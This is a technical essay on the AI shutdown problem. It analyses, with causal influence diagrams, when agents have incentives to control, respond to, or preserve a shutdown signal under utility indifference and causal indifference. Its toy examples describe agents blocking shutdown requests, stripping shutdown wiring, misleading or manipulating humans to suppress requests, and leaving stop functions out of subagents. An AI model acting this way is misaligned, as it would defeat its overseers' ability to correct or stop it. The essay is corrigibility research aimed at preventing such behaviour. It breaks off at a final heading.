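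This limitation is serious for the shutdown signal. Every shutdown problem contains a path from D1 through H to the shutdown event S, and an agent's task reward normally depends on whether it has shut down. So the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on H even before any compensation is added. A compensating reward leaves that path in place and makes the reward depend directly on H as well. If compensation removes the incentive, it does so through the reward's numerical values, so the diagram of the actual reward cannot show that the incentive is gone.

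### Causing and preventing requests

The definition requires only that two expected utilities differ, so it does not distinguish an agent that benefits from fewer shutdown requests from one that benefits from more. Suppose the designers assign a utility of 20 to stopping, and the agent can provoke a request without losing any utility. It provokes one and gets 20. If H instead took the value it would have had under LEAVE, the agent would keep running half the time for 10 and stop half the time for 20, an average of 15. Because these utilities differ, this agent has an instrumental control incentive on H, as the blocking agent does.

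The incentive can be present even when the agent's effect on the signal lowers its own expected reward. Suppose a plain maximiser has only two options, LEAVE and a noisy tool that increases its reward to 13 if it keeps running. The noise annoys the human, who now asks for shutdown in 60% of cases. The tool's expected reward is 0.4 × 13 = 5.2, slightly more than the 5 for LEAVE, so the agent uses it. If the agent used the tool but the signal were the one LEAVE would have produced, it would expect 0.5 × 13 = 6.5. The definition is met because 5.2 and 6.5 differ, but the agent accepts the extra shutdown requests only for the sake of the tool.

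To find which way an agent would prefer to push the signal, one must use the model's functions to compare its expected utility under do(H=1) and do(H=0).

### Two decisions

The definition and the criterion cover a single decision, but a shutdown problem has two. What the agent gains at D1 by influencing the signal depends on how it will use the signal at D2. If we fix the rule for D2 in advance, whether the agent has an incentive at D1 to control the signal may depend on which rule we choose.

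Carey defines four versions of an incentive at a given decision. The incentive is *A-optimal* if it is present for every optimal policy the other decisions could follow, and *E-optimal* if it is present for at least one. It is *A-pre-optimal* if it is present for every policy, optimal or not, and *E-pre-optimal* if it is present for at least one. The optimal versions suit a fully trained system, and the pre-optimal versions also cover systems that still choose badly.

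Carey's example is a lock with the combination 9-9. The agent chooses the first digit and then the second, and earns 1 if the lock opens. If the first digit is 9, the agent needs the second to be 9, so it has an instrumental control incentive on the second digit. If the first digit is 8, the lock stays shut whatever the second digit is, so the agent has no such incentive. The incentive is A-optimal because every optimal policy starts with 9. It is not A-pre-optimal, because a policy that starts with 8 removes it.

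An A-pre-optimal incentive is always A-optimal, an A-optimal one is always E-optimal, and an E-optimal one is always E-pre-optimal. E-pre-optimality is therefore the easiest to satisfy. One can test for it by treating every other decision as a chance variable and looking for a path from the remaining decision through X to a utility node. If there is no such path, all four versions of the incentive are absent.

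In a shutdown problem, the rule the agent follows at D2 can create an incentive at D1 to control the shutdown signal. Suppose the wiring only delivers the human's message, D2 determines whether the agent stops, and STRIP is unavailable. A plain maximiser carries on at D2 whatever the message, so the signal doesn't affect its reward and it has no incentive at D1 to control it. If the rule at D2 is instead to stop when asked, the best choice at D1 becomes BLOCK, and the incentive appears. This incentive is E-pre-optimal only, because no optimal policy for the plain maximiser includes obedience. Designers want obedience, but if they impose it at D2 and change nothing else, they give the agent a reason to interfere at D1.

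Utility indifference is meant to make an agent respond to a shutdown request without giving it an incentive to control the shutdown signal. The rule to hold fixed at D2 is then to maximise $R^S$ after a request and $R^N$ otherwise.

### Whether indifference removes the incentive

Carey and Everitt report that indifference methods remove the instrumental control incentive on the shutdown instruction. They credit this to Everitt and colleagues, whose 2021 paper contains the general definition and criterion.

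The claim holds in the four-option example. With STRIP unavailable, the compensated agent chooses CHARM and gets 11 whether or not a request comes, so substituting a different signal would not change its payoff. The agent misleads the human for the extra point the reports bring. The drop in requests is a side effect, which falls under the separate concept of an impact incentive.

Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive on one variable matters in practice only if no other variable acts as a proxy for it. The human's beliefs are a proxy for the human's requests, so an agent with a reason to distort those beliefs can suppress requests just as reliably as an agent with a reason to suppress them directly.

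The result also depends on exact compensation. Suppose the designers' figure is too high by a small amount e. After CHARM, a request comes in a quarter of cases, and the agent expects 11 + e/4. With LEAVE's signal, a request would come in half of cases, and the agent would expect 11 + e/2. These expected values differ unless e is zero, so the incentive returns, although it is weak when the error is small.

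A larger problem arises when the shutdown request carries information about the reward. Suppose a task gives a reward of 20 or 0 with equal probability, and stopping on request gives $R^S = 0$. By default, the human requests shutdown half the time, regardless of the task's reward. The agent can WATCH, which changes nothing, or ARRANGE for the request to come exactly when the task's reward is 0.

After WATCH, the absence of a request is uninformative, so $\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H=1]$ is 10. After ARRANGE, the request is absent only if the task yields 20 points, so the same expectation is 20, and the compensation rises to 20 as well. The agent would give up anything less than 10 points to make the arrangement, though it has no effect on what the task yields. The mechanical arm that Soares and colleagues described appeals to the agent for the same reason. Decision theorists call this *managing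 the news*, which means choosing an act because it would be a good sign rather than because it would do any good.

The advantage disappears under the intervention do(H=1). Setting the signal from outside does not change the task's reward, so $\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid do(H=1)]$ is 10 after either choice.

ARRANGE is this agent's only optimal choice and earns it 20 in every case, either from the task or from the compensation. If the signal were instead the one that WATCH would have produced, a request would come half the time and the agent would collect its compensation of 20. The other half of the time, it would run the task for an average of 10. It would therefore expect 15 instead of 20, so the definition implies an instrumental control incentive on H. The compensation makes the agent indifferent to *how often* the request comes, but the agent still gains by choosing *in which cases* it comes.

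This seems to contradict Carey and Everitt, but their formula and their diagram differ. In the formula, the agent maximises the conditional expectation $\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H=1]$ at D1. In the diagram, the agent imagines a signal fixed from outside, with no arrow from D1 to that signal, and the reward depends on what would follow from it. No path leads from D1 through the signal to the reward, so the criterion excludes the incentive. But the diagram represents the intervention do(H=1), whereas the formula conditions on H=1. For the formula, the claim can be relied on only if the shutdown request would carry no information about the agent's rewards, whatever the agent did at D1. This condition is demanding because people tend to ask for a shutdown when they dislike how a task is going.

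Using interventions to calculate the compensation is not enough to repair the formula. The compensation after ARRANGE would be 10 instead of 20, but the agent would still get 20 from the task whenever no request came, and 10 whenever one did, for an average of 15.

| Choice at D1 | Original compensation | Compensation calculated with do(H=1) and do(H=0) | Whole score calculated with do(H=1) |
|---|---|---|---|
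| WATCH | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| ARRANGE | 20 | 15 | 10 |

The advantage of ARRANGE vanishes only when the entire score at D1 comes from an imagined signal that the agent cannot influence.

### Intent to influence the signal

The noisy tool example showed that an agent can have an instrumental control incentive on a variable even when its effect on that variable only lowers the agent's own utility. Formal definitions of intent are stricter because they require the influence to be the reason for choosing one policy over another. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner proposed one such definition in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), and Ward and colleagues developed it further in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024). In the thesis, Carey restates it as *additive* intent and adds a *subtractive* counterpart.

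Let $\pi^*$ be the chosen policy and $\pi'$ an alternative with lower expected utility. For additive intent, one lets the agent follow $\pi'$ but gives some set of variables Z the values they would have had under $\pi^*$. The agent intended to influence those variables if this makes the worse policy at least as good as the better one,

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi'}[U_{Z_{\pi^*}}] \geq \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U],$$

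and if no smaller set contained in Z would do. Subtractive intent starts from the better policy and takes its influence away. It requires a smallest set Z for which

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U_{Z_{\pi'}}] \leq \mathbb{E}^{\pi'}[U].$$

The plain maximiser that chooses BLOCK over LEAVE has both kinds of intent towards H. An agent that chose LEAVE but got BLOCK's signal would earn 10, more than the 9 for BLOCK. An agent that chose BLOCK but got LEAVE's signal would expect 4.5, less than the 5 for LEAVE.

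The agent uses the noisy tool for the higher reward it gets if it keeps running, and does not intend to influence H. If it chose LEAVE but still got the extra requests, its expected reward would be 4, less than the 5.2 it expects from using the tool. If it used the tool without causing extra requests, its expected reward would be 6.5, more than the 5 it expects from LEAVE.

The additive and subtractive forms of intent can differ on whether an agent intends a backup measure. Suppose a shutdown request is certain to come and would leave the agent with no reward. The agent can take one action that both jams the human's phone and hides their car keys. Jamming the phone is enough to secure a reward of 10. Hiding the keys alone would delay the shutdown long enough to earn 2, but it adds nothing once the phone is jammed. Additive intent includes only the jamming, because that alone earns the full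 10. Subtractive intent also includes hiding the keys, because the agent would still earn 2 without the jamming and does as badly as if it had done nothing only when both effects are removed. The subtractive form looks more useful for an overseer who wants to know about every measure an agent has taken against shutdown.

Both forms have the same graphical criterion as the instrumental control incentive, a directed path from the decision through the variable to utility. Unlike that incentive, they involve a comparison with a particular alternative and use a model of what the agent believes rather than of how things are. An agent that wrongly thinks a switch controls its shutdown signal can intend to influence the signal by flipping the switch, even though it has no instrumental control incentive there in a correct model.

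Carey and Everitt also report that indifference removes the intent to influence the instruction. The ARRANGE example is a counterexample to this too, at least for the conditional formula. An agent that chose WATCH would expect 15 if it got either the arranged signal or the larger compensation alone, and 20 if it got both. The smallest sufficient set therefore contains the signal and the compensation, so the agent intends to influence both. The subtractive test gives the same answer, since the agent falls back to 10 only if it loses both.

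### Thornley's theorem

One can derive an agent's interest in a shutdown button without a diagram. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a 2024 result by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent with three options. The agent can Leave the button alone, so that somebody presses it with probability g; Prevent pressing, which lowers the probability to f; or Press the button itself, which raises it to h.

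Thornley makes six assumptions, one of which is that the agent plans by backward induction, working out its later choices first and then choosing the earlier ones in light of them. Another is that the agent cares only about the resulting lotteries (sets of possible outcomes with their probabilities), not about whether anybody has manipulated the button. Under the six assumptions, the agent acts on its preference between the lotteries available after a press and those available without one. If it thinks it can do more good by carrying on, it chooses Prevent, and if it prefers what follows a press, it causes one.

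For an agent that maximises expected utility, the calculation is short. Let $v_1$ be the value of the best lottery without a press and $v_0$ the value of the best lottery after one. Choosing Prevent instead of Leave changes expected utility by

$$(g - f)(v_1 - v_0).$$

Since g is larger than f, the sign of the expression depends only on whether $v_1$ exceeds $v_0$. The theorem therefore gives the direction of the incentive, which the definition of an instrumental control incentive does not specify. It also shows that the compensation must be exact, because the expression is zero only if the two values are equal.

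According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, some natural replies to Thornley are incompatible with the assumption that the agent is indifferent to manipulation of the button, while others are compatible with it. An agent trained to dislike tampering as such would violate the assumption. Utility indifference can keep it, because it adjusts the values of the lotteries instead. The calculation requires those values to stay the same whichever of the three options the agent picks. ARRANGE breaks this requirement because it leaves the probability of a request at one half but raises the expected payment from the task, given no request, from 10 to 20.

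## The incentive to respond to the shutdown signal

If the shutdown signal only delivers the human's message to the agent, an ordinary utility maximiser has no incentive to control the signal or respond to it. Designers want the agent's choice at D2 to depend on H, so they need to know when an optimal agent benefits from using what it observes.

### Material observations and value of information

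In the fourth post of the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to water his lawn. He has seen the weather forecast and knows whether his newspaper has arrived. The forecast helps him water more on dry days and less on wet ones, but the newspaper's arrival makes no difference to how much water the grass needs.

An observation is *material* if the agent's highest achievable expected utility falls when the agent loses that observation. Let $\mathcal{V}^*(M)$ be the highest expected utility in a model M, and let $M_{X \not\to D}$ be the same model without the arrow from X to the decision D. Then X is material if

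$$\mathcal{V}^*(M_{X \not\to D}) < \mathcal{V}^*(M).$$

Materiality concerns only what the agent already observes. *Value of information* extends the idea to variables the agent does not observe. To test one, we add an arrow from the variable to the decision and check whether the new observation is material. In the game where a player guesses how a fair coin has landed, Carey calculates that seeing the coin first raises the best expected payoff from 0.5 to 1, so the coin's value of information is 0.5. The test excludes variables that the decision affects, because an arrow from such a variable back to the decision would create a loop.

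### d-separation

A diagram without numbers can show that an observation is useless if we trace how information could travel from the observation to the utility. Influence runs only along the arrows, but information can also travel against them. For example, rain causes wet ground, so wet ground is evidence of rain.

A path here is any sequence of connected arrows, whichever way they point. Suppose somebody knows the values of a set of variables Z. A path is *blocked* if it contains either of the following:

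- a chain A → B → C or a fork A ← B → C, where B is in Z;
- a collider A → B ← C, where neither B nor anything downstream of B is in Z.

Knowing the middle variable blocks the path in a chain or fork, but opens it in a collider. For example, burnt toast and a house fire can each set off a smoke alarm, and the two are normally independent. Once you hear the alarm, though, finding burnt toast makes a fire less likely. If Z blocks every path between two variables, then Z *d-separates* them, and they are statistically independent given Z in every model with that diagram.

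In Mr Jones's diagram, the weather affects both the forecast and the grass, the sprinkler affects the grass, and arrows run from the forecast and the newspaper to the sprinkler decision. To test whether the forecast may help him, we take as known the decision and his other observation, the newspaper. The path forecast ← weather → grass is a fork, and it is open because he doesn't know the weather, so the forecast may help.

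To test whether the newspaper is d-separated from the grass, we take the sprinkler decision and the forecast as known. The path newspaper → sprinkler → grass is a chain, and the known decision blocks it. In the path newspaper → sprinkler ← forecast ← weather → grass, the known decision opens the collider at the sprinkler, but the known forecast blocks the path. The newspaper is therefore d-separated from the grass.

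Everitt and colleagues use the standard term *nonrequisite* for an observation like the newspaper. Let $U^D$ be the utility nodes downstream of D, and $\mathrm{Pa}^D$ everything the agent observes at D. An observation X is nonrequisite if

$$X \perp U^D \mid (\mathrm{Pa}^D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\},$$

where ⊥ stands for d-separation. They prove that a diagram with one decision admits positive value of information for X exactly when X is requisite once the arrow from X to D is in place. That a nonrequisite observation is useless follows from the independence. The converse took more work, because an open path allows X and the utility to be statistically dependent, and knowing a dependent variable need not lead to better decisions. For every diagram with an open path, they construct a model in which it does.

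### The response incentive

A material observation affects what an optimal agent does. So may variables the agent never sees, if their effects reach one of its observations. A policy *responds* to a variable X if, for some intervention do(X=x) and some setting ε of the random inputs, the decision changes:

$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon).$$

There is a *response incentive* on X if every optimal policy responds to X, meaning that an intervention on X can change the agent's decision while its policy stays fixed. For the shutdown signal, the test is whether the agent's existing rule for D2 would give a different decision if somebody set H to the other value.

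A diagram admits a response incentive on X if and only if its *minimal reduction* contains a directed path from X to the decision D. Everitt and colleagues use this term for the diagram that remains after deleting the arrows into D from all nonrequisite observations. If there is no such path, some optimal policy ignores every nonrequisite observation, and changes to X cannot affect the decision under that policy. If there is one, the functions in the model can be chosen so that the path carries useful information and every optimal policy must respond to changes in X.

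A variable can have a response incentive without having value of information, and vice versa. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the student's education and grades. Gender affects neither school nor grades, so the arrow from gender to the prediction is nonrequisite and is removed. The arrow from the school stays, so the diagram admits a response incentive on race, although knowing an applicant's race would add nothing to knowing the school. If the university hides the school from the predictor, knowing race would become useful, but the diagram would no longer admit a response incentive on race because no path would lead from race to the prediction.

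An agent that acts on shutdown requests also responds to whatever causes those requests, which may include real harm, a false report of harm, or someone bumping the button by accident.

### Responding because the signal selects the goal

When analysing D2, one can treat D1 as a chance variable that the agent remembers. If the agent is a plain maximiser and the wiring only delivers a message, only two paths connect H to the reward R. Conditioning on D2 blocks H → D2 → S → R, and conditioning on D1 blocks H ← D1 → R. H is therefore nonrequisite, so the diagram rules out a response incentive.

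Utility indifference adds an arrow from H to the reward, because the request determines whether $R^N$ or $R^S$ counts. Nothing can block a single-arrow path, so H becomes requisite and the diagram admits a response incentive at D2.

The four-option example shows that the incentive is present. Suppose the agent chose LEAVE and now decides at D2 whether to stop. $R^N$ is 10 for carrying on and 0 for stopping, $R^S$ is -20 for carrying on and 0 for stopping, and the compensation stays at 10. As before, the human asks for shutdown in half the cases.

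| Rule at D2 | Score if H=1 | Score if H=0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop only if asked | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Always carry on | 10 | -10 | 0 |
| Always stop | 0 | 10 | 5 |

An agent that could not observe H would do best by always stopping, which scores 5 points on average. Observing H is therefore worth 5 points, and the only optimal rule responds to it. The compensation adds the same 5 points to every rule's average score, so the agent responds only because $R^S$ is higher for stopping and $R^N$ is higher for carrying on.

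In the original wiring, H=0 stops the agent whatever it chooses, which adds an arrow from H to S. Even a plain maximiser's diagram then admits a response incentive, through the open path H → S → R. But the example has no such incentive, because the agent's choice makes no difference after a shutdown request. Always trying to carry on is therefore an optimal policy, and the wiring turns the agent off even though its decision doesn't respond to the request.

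### Responding because the signal is evidence

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes a different reason to respond. Its robot aims to maximize the human's utility but is unsure what that utility is. The robot is considering an action worth $U_a$ to the human. It can bypass the human and act at once, which yields $U_a$, switch itself off, which yields 0, or propose the action and wait, which lets the human decide whether to switch it off.

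A rational human allows the action when $U_a$ is at least 0 and otherwise switches the robot off. Waiting is then worth the expected value of $\max(U_a, 0)$, which is never less than the expected value of acting at once or of switching off. The advantage of waiting over the better of those two is

$$\Delta = \min\{\mathbb{E}[U_a \mid U_a>0]\Pr(U_a>0),\ \mathbb{E}[-U_a \mid U_a<0]\Pr(U_a<0)\}.$$

The incentive Δ is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or harm the human. In the four-option example, carrying on is worth 4 to the human in harmless cases and -10 in harmful ones. A robot that gives each case a probability of one half expects -3 from acting at once, 0 from switching off and 2 from waiting, so Δ is 2.

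The human moves last in this game. To compare it with D2, we can instead have the robot decide after hearing the human's verdict, H. If the robot follows the verdict, its expected utility is still 2. L stands for the human's values, including whether this run is harmful to them. L affects both H and the utility U, which gives the fork H ← L → U. The robot doesn't observe L, so the fork is open and H is requisite, even with no arrow from H to U.

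The fork exists only if the human's choice depends on L. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a person who can switch the robot off with lightning that might strike it. If shutdown comes with a fixed probability unrelated to $U_a$, the expected payoff from waiting is a weighted average of $U_a$ and 0, which cannot exceed the larger of the two.

### When the signal is no longer evidence

Now suppose the robot observes L before D2. L is the middle of the fork, so observing it blocks the path between H and the utility. No other path between them is open, so H becomes nonrequisite and the minimal reduction no longer includes the arrow from H to D2. Mr Jones could likewise ignore the forecast if he could observe the weather that matters for his grass.

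Knowing the human's utility function exactly is not enough for this to happen, because the robot may still lack some fact about the world that the human has, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) state the condition precisely for a version of the game in which each side sees only part of the situation. The human's observations are *redundant* if they are independent of the true state given what the AI has observed. In that case, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the AI never waits for the human. This can happen even when neither side knows the full state.

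Utility indifference doesn't have this weakness. An indifferent agent that knew everything about L would still respond, because the arrow from H to its reward would remain.

A robot that is mistakenly certain of $U_a$ has no response incentive, just like one that knows $U_a$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the robot is certain of $U_a$, waiting is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. In that case, waiting ties with the robot's own best choice, so some optimal policy ignores the human. If the human sometimes errs, waiting is strictly worse than that choice.

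To predict the behaviour of a robot that is certain but wrong about L, a designer has to draw the diagram from the robot's beliefs. L is a constant in that diagram, so the shutdown signal cannot be evidence about it. In a diagram of the real situation, L is unobserved and the fork is open, so a designer who used this diagram might wrongly conclude that the robot has a reason to respond to the signal.

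The incentive can disappear well before the robot is certain that a run is harmless. Suppose the robot thinks that only 1% of runs are harmful, and knows that the human requests shutdown in all harmful runs and, by mistake, in 5% of harmless ones. About 83% of requests are then mistakes. After a request, the robot expects carrying on to be worth about 1.6 to the human, compared with 0 for stopping, so it carries on. The diagram still admits a response incentive, but the robot has none with these numbers.

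A robot is sometimes right to ignore the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to show an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes their result as a fine balance, in which a robot has less incentive to let an irrational human switch it off if it is too sure of what the human wants. But a robot with mistaken beliefs applies the same reasoning to a competent adult.

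A robot's uncertainty about the human's values may also give it no incentive to respond to the shutdown signal. In the sign-error example from Carey's paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the human's recommendation is evidence about the value of the risky path, but the faulty system prefers that path at either value it considers possible.

### Responding without obeying

A response incentive requires only that the decision change when the signal changes. A policy that always does the opposite of what the human asks meets this requirement as well as an obedient one does.

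Carey's thesis contains such a policy for the chatbot, which can manipulate users so that they ask for shutdown exactly when they value the conversation. Suppose the chatbot's goal is the user's utility, but it can't observe whether the user values talking. It can leave the user alone and do as asked, for an expected utility of 1/2. It can also manipulate the user and then disobey every request, which ends exactly the conversations that the user doesn't value and also has an expected utility of 1/2. Both policies are optimal and respond to H, so there is a response incentive.

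The same can happen without manipulation. Garber and colleagues describe an AI that helps a person delete files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0.

| Operating system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
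|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | -5 |
| Version 2.0 | -1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth -1 on average, and to agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. Their expected payoff is then 1. Garber and colleagues show that the expected payoff rises to 7/4 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. So an AI with private information may bypass a perfectly rational human who shares its goal. They also show that giving the human more information can make the AI defer less often.

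If the AI instead hears the human's verdict before it decides, a refusal reveals version 1.0 and agreement reveals version 2.0. The AI should follow the verdict if the code is modern. If the code is legacy, it should do the opposite, running the code after a refusal and holding back after agreement. The AI therefore always responds to the verdict, but half the time it reverses it for the human's benefit. This yields an average of 2, the most that anyone could achieve with full knowledge.

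Disobedience can also come from a simple error. If a programmer swapped $R^N$ and $R^S$, the indifferent agent would do the opposite of what it was told, but its diagram would be identical to the correct one. Everitt, Fox and colleagues acknowledge that the graphical analysis shows only whether there is some incentive to respond, and they leave when an agent will respond *appropriately* to further work. Obedience therefore has to be defined separately, by whether shutdown follows when somebody sets H to 0.

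### Response makes control possible

The criteria for response and control together constrain any design that relies on a signal. Suppose that the agent's first decision can affect H and that the diagram admits a response incentive on H at D2. Then it also admits an instrumental control incentive on H at D1. The derivation has four steps:

1. By assumption, a directed path leads from D1 to H.
2. By the response criterion, a directed path leads from H to D2 in the minimal reduction, and therefore in the full diagram.
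3. The last arrow on that path comes from a requisite observation. If no utility node were downstream of D2, every observation would be nonrequisite, because there would be no utility for it to inform. So a directed path leads from D2 to a utility node.
4. Joined together, these paths give D1 ⇢ H ⇢ D2 ⇢ R, where each dashed arrow stands for a directed path. This is a directed path from D1 through H to utility, which is the criterion for a control incentive.

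This argument combines two criteria that Everitt and colleagues prove as separate theorems in the same paper. Carey's thesis comes close to it in a remark about agents with several decisions. Carey writes that an agent can intentionally manipulate a variable only if a path runs from its decision through that variable to the outcome. Wherever the path passes through another of the agent's decisions, the observation that leads into that decision must be material. Carey thus reasons from manipulation to the use of information, whereas the argument above reasons from the use of information to possible control.

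Because the control criterion treats D2 as a chance variable, it guarantees only that the incentive exists for some functions and some rule at D2, and that rule need not be optimal. But the incentive also occurs in agents that behave optimally at D2. If the indifferent agent in the four-option example loses its compensation and STRIP is unavailable, it still stops when asked, because $R^S$ favours stopping. At D1, it expects 5 from LEAVE and 9 from BLOCK, so it blocks the request.

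The control incentive can be benign. Suppose an agent maximises the human's utility, doesn't know whether the run is harmful, and can choose LEAVE, BLOCK or CHARM. After LEAVE, it can follow the human's request and expect a utility of 2. After BLOCK or CHARM, the signal is so poor that the agent does best to stop in every case, which gives 0. It therefore chooses LEAVE. If it chose LEAVE but received and followed the signal that CHARM would have produced, the human's expected utility would be -0.5. Because this differs from 2, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the signal, in this case to keep it accurate. Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out that Mr Jones would value control over the forecast for the same reason, since he would like it to be more accurate.

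Designers could in principle keep the response without the possibility of control by cutting the path from D1 to H. But the human would then have to decide without being affected by anything the agent had done, and the human usually wants to stop the agent because of something it has done. Cutting the path from H to D2 instead would remove the response, and cutting every path from D2 to the reward would leave the agent no reason to prefer one choice over another.

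Two approaches remain. The first, exact compensation, keeps all the arrows and sets the reward's values so that the agent gains nothing by changing the signal, provided that the request carries no information about the rewards. The second changes the objective so that the agent evaluates its first decision using an imagined signal that D1 cannot affect. This agent can still plan a response to that signal at D2, but the first step of the derivation does not hold for this agent.

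The converse is false. With the original wiring and STRIP unavailable, the plain maximiser has no response incentive at D2, but it still gains 4 points by blocking the request, because the signal affects its reward through the wiring whatever the agent decides.

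## The incentive to preserve the shutdown channel

An agent that leaves the shutdown signal alone and responds to it can still fail to stop if something between the signal and the shutdown event is broken. The utility-indifferent agent can fail in this way after STRIP.

The papers that define incentives on causal influence diagrams have no separate concept for an incentive to keep the shutdown channel working. Carey's thesis defines response, instrumental control and impact incentives. Carey and Everitt cover the channel in their definition of obedience, which requires that a request actually lead to shutdown, including of any subagents. This definition constrains the agent's behaviour but does not explain why an agent would comply. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists as a separate aim that the AI should want to preserve the switch and its function, even if it can modify itself, and should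 not want to prevent or cause a press. The existing definitions are enough to express this aim as an incentive, which one can call a *preservation incentive*.

### Adding the channel to the diagram

Let W be 1 if the shutdown channel works and 0 if it is broken. W lies on a path from the first decision to the shutdown event,

D1 → W → S,

and S also depends on H and D2. In the four-option example, a request stops the agent if W=1 and has no effect if W=0. STRIP sets W to 0, and the other three options leave it at 1.

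An agent has a preservation incentive if it has an instrumental control incentive on W and would expect more utility with the channel working than with it broken:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U_{W=1}] > \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U_{W=0}].$$

The inequality is needed because an instrumental control incentive on W does not establish whether the agent does better with W working or broken. For example, the plain maximiser chooses STRIP and gets 12 in every case. If the wiring kept working after STRIP, as it would have under LEAVE, a request would stop the agent half the time and its expected utility would be 6. The maximiser therefore has an instrumental control incentive on W, but it does better when W is broken.

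The utility-indifferent agent also chooses STRIP. At D1 it ranks its options by $\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H=1]$, the normal reward it expects if no request comes. The wiring does nothing unless a request comes, so this expected reward is 12 whether W is 1 or 0, and the agent has no instrumental control incentive on W. This missing incentive is the neglect that Soares and colleagues described. Because of it, the agent also leaves a broken channel unrepaired if the repair would lower its expected reward at all.

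The reward formula, read literally, gives a different answer. The first decision fixes the compensation, which for STRIP is 32. If the agent chose STRIP and the wiring kept working, $R^S$ would be 0 after a request instead of -20. The agent would receive 32 after a request and 12 otherwise, an average of 22. That is a preservation incentive by the definition above, yet the agent strips the wiring. It can never have both the compensation of 32 and working wiring, because 20 of the 32 points make up for the wiring being broken. To predict what the agent does, one has to let the compensation change with W, which makes the total 12 either way.

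The agent has no interest in W until a shutdown request arrives. After that, only $R^S$ matters to it, and it would repair the wiring if it could, but the parts may already have been used in another machine.

The channel can consist of subagents, in which case W is 1 if every subagent will stop when told to, and 0 otherwise. The agent in *Corrigibility* that writes software for construction machinery chooses W when it decides whether to include a stop function. The channel can also include an agent's own later behavior. An agent able to rewrite its code could break the channel by removing the rule that makes it obey at D2.

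### Causal indifference

A preservation incentive requires an objective that gives some weight to what happens after a request. *Causal indifference* does this. Carey and Everitt trace it to Jessica Taylor's *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference* (2016) and write its objective as

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[R^N \mid do(H=1)] + \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[R^S \mid do(H=0)].$$

The agent calculates its normal reward as if something outside the model had prevented the shutdown request, and its shutdown reward as if something outside the model had issued it. Its score is the sum of the two. Because both signals are imposed from outside, the agent's action at D1 can't change the weight of either reward. The shutdown reward $R^S$ is 0 if the agent and its subagents have shut down and -k otherwise, where k is a positive number that the designers choose.

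| Option at D1 | $R^N$ under do(H=1) | $R^S$ under do(H=0) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAVE | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| BLOCK | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| STRIP | 12 | -k | 12 - k |
| CHARM | 11 | 0 | 11 |

The table for utility indifference has gaps for BLOCK because the formula conditions on a request that BLOCK makes impossible. Here the intervention issues the request whether or not the agent blocks it, so every option has a score.

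If k is above 1, the agent no longer strips the wiring. It chooses CHARM, and if W were then 0 instead of 1, its score would fall from 11 to 11 - k. This is a preservation incentive of size k. More generally, when the channel has no other use, the incentive is

$$k \cdot \big[P(S \neq 0 \mid do(H=0, W=0)) - P(S \neq 0 \mid do(H=0, W=1))\big],$$

the penalty for a failed shutdown times the amount by which a broken channel raises the chance of one.

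By the same reasoning, the agent has an incentive to repair a channel that has broken by accident, as long as the repair work lowers its utility by less than k.

The agent chooses CHARM because misleading reports add a point to its reward without damaging the wiring. The human's expected utility is -0.5 under CHARM, compared with -3 under STRIP and 2 under LEAVE. Protecting the channel therefore prevents most of the harm, but the human would still be better off without the agent. In Carey and Everitt's toy model of manipulation, a causally indifferent agent also picks the same policy as a utility-indifferent one.

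### How large the penalty has to be

The preservation incentive exists for every positive k, but it determines the agent's behaviour only if k is larger than the gain from breaking the channel. In the example that gain is 1, the difference between STRIP and CHARM. If CHARM were unavailable, k would have to exceed 2. Carey and Everitt prove that a large enough k ensures obedience under certain conditions, but designers don't always know how large k must be. An agent with k set to 20 would still leave the stop function out of its machines' software if that added 500 to the normal reward.

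Small amounts of damage are harder to prevent than a complete break. Suppose that removing one part of the wiring raises the chance of a failed shutdown by 0.4 percentage points. With k at 20, this lowers the agent's expected utility by 0.08, so the agent takes the part if using it for the task adds 0.1. It may then take another part for the same reason.

The penalty also has a flaw when there are many subagents, because S=0 requires all of them to stop. Once the agent has a single subagent that nobody can stop, it will receive the full penalty after any request. Making ten more doesn't increase the penalty, so the preservation incentive disappears just when the situation is getting worse. A penalty for each subagent still running would avoid this, but somebody would have to count them.

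Taylor's version has a weight, q, that shows how the two kinds of indifference are related. The normal utility gets weight q and the shutdown utility gets 1 - q. With q at 1/2, the agent ranks its options exactly as in the table. For other values, CHARM beats STRIP only if

$$k > \frac{q}{1-q}.$$

If q is 0.99, k must exceed 99. As q approaches 1, no fixed penalty is enough, and the agent neglects its wiring, just as a utility-indifferent agent does. Taylor notes that a q very close to 1 gives a variant of utility indifference.

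Carey and Everitt use the same diagram for both methods to rule out an incentive to control the imagined signal. In that diagram, D1 still has a path through W to the reward, so the graph allows an incentive on the channel for both agents. The imagined signal is always 1 under utility indifference, but can be 0 or 1 under causal indifference. The agent that neglects its wiring and the agent that protects it therefore have the same graph and can be distinguished only by the numbers.

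### Taylor's objections

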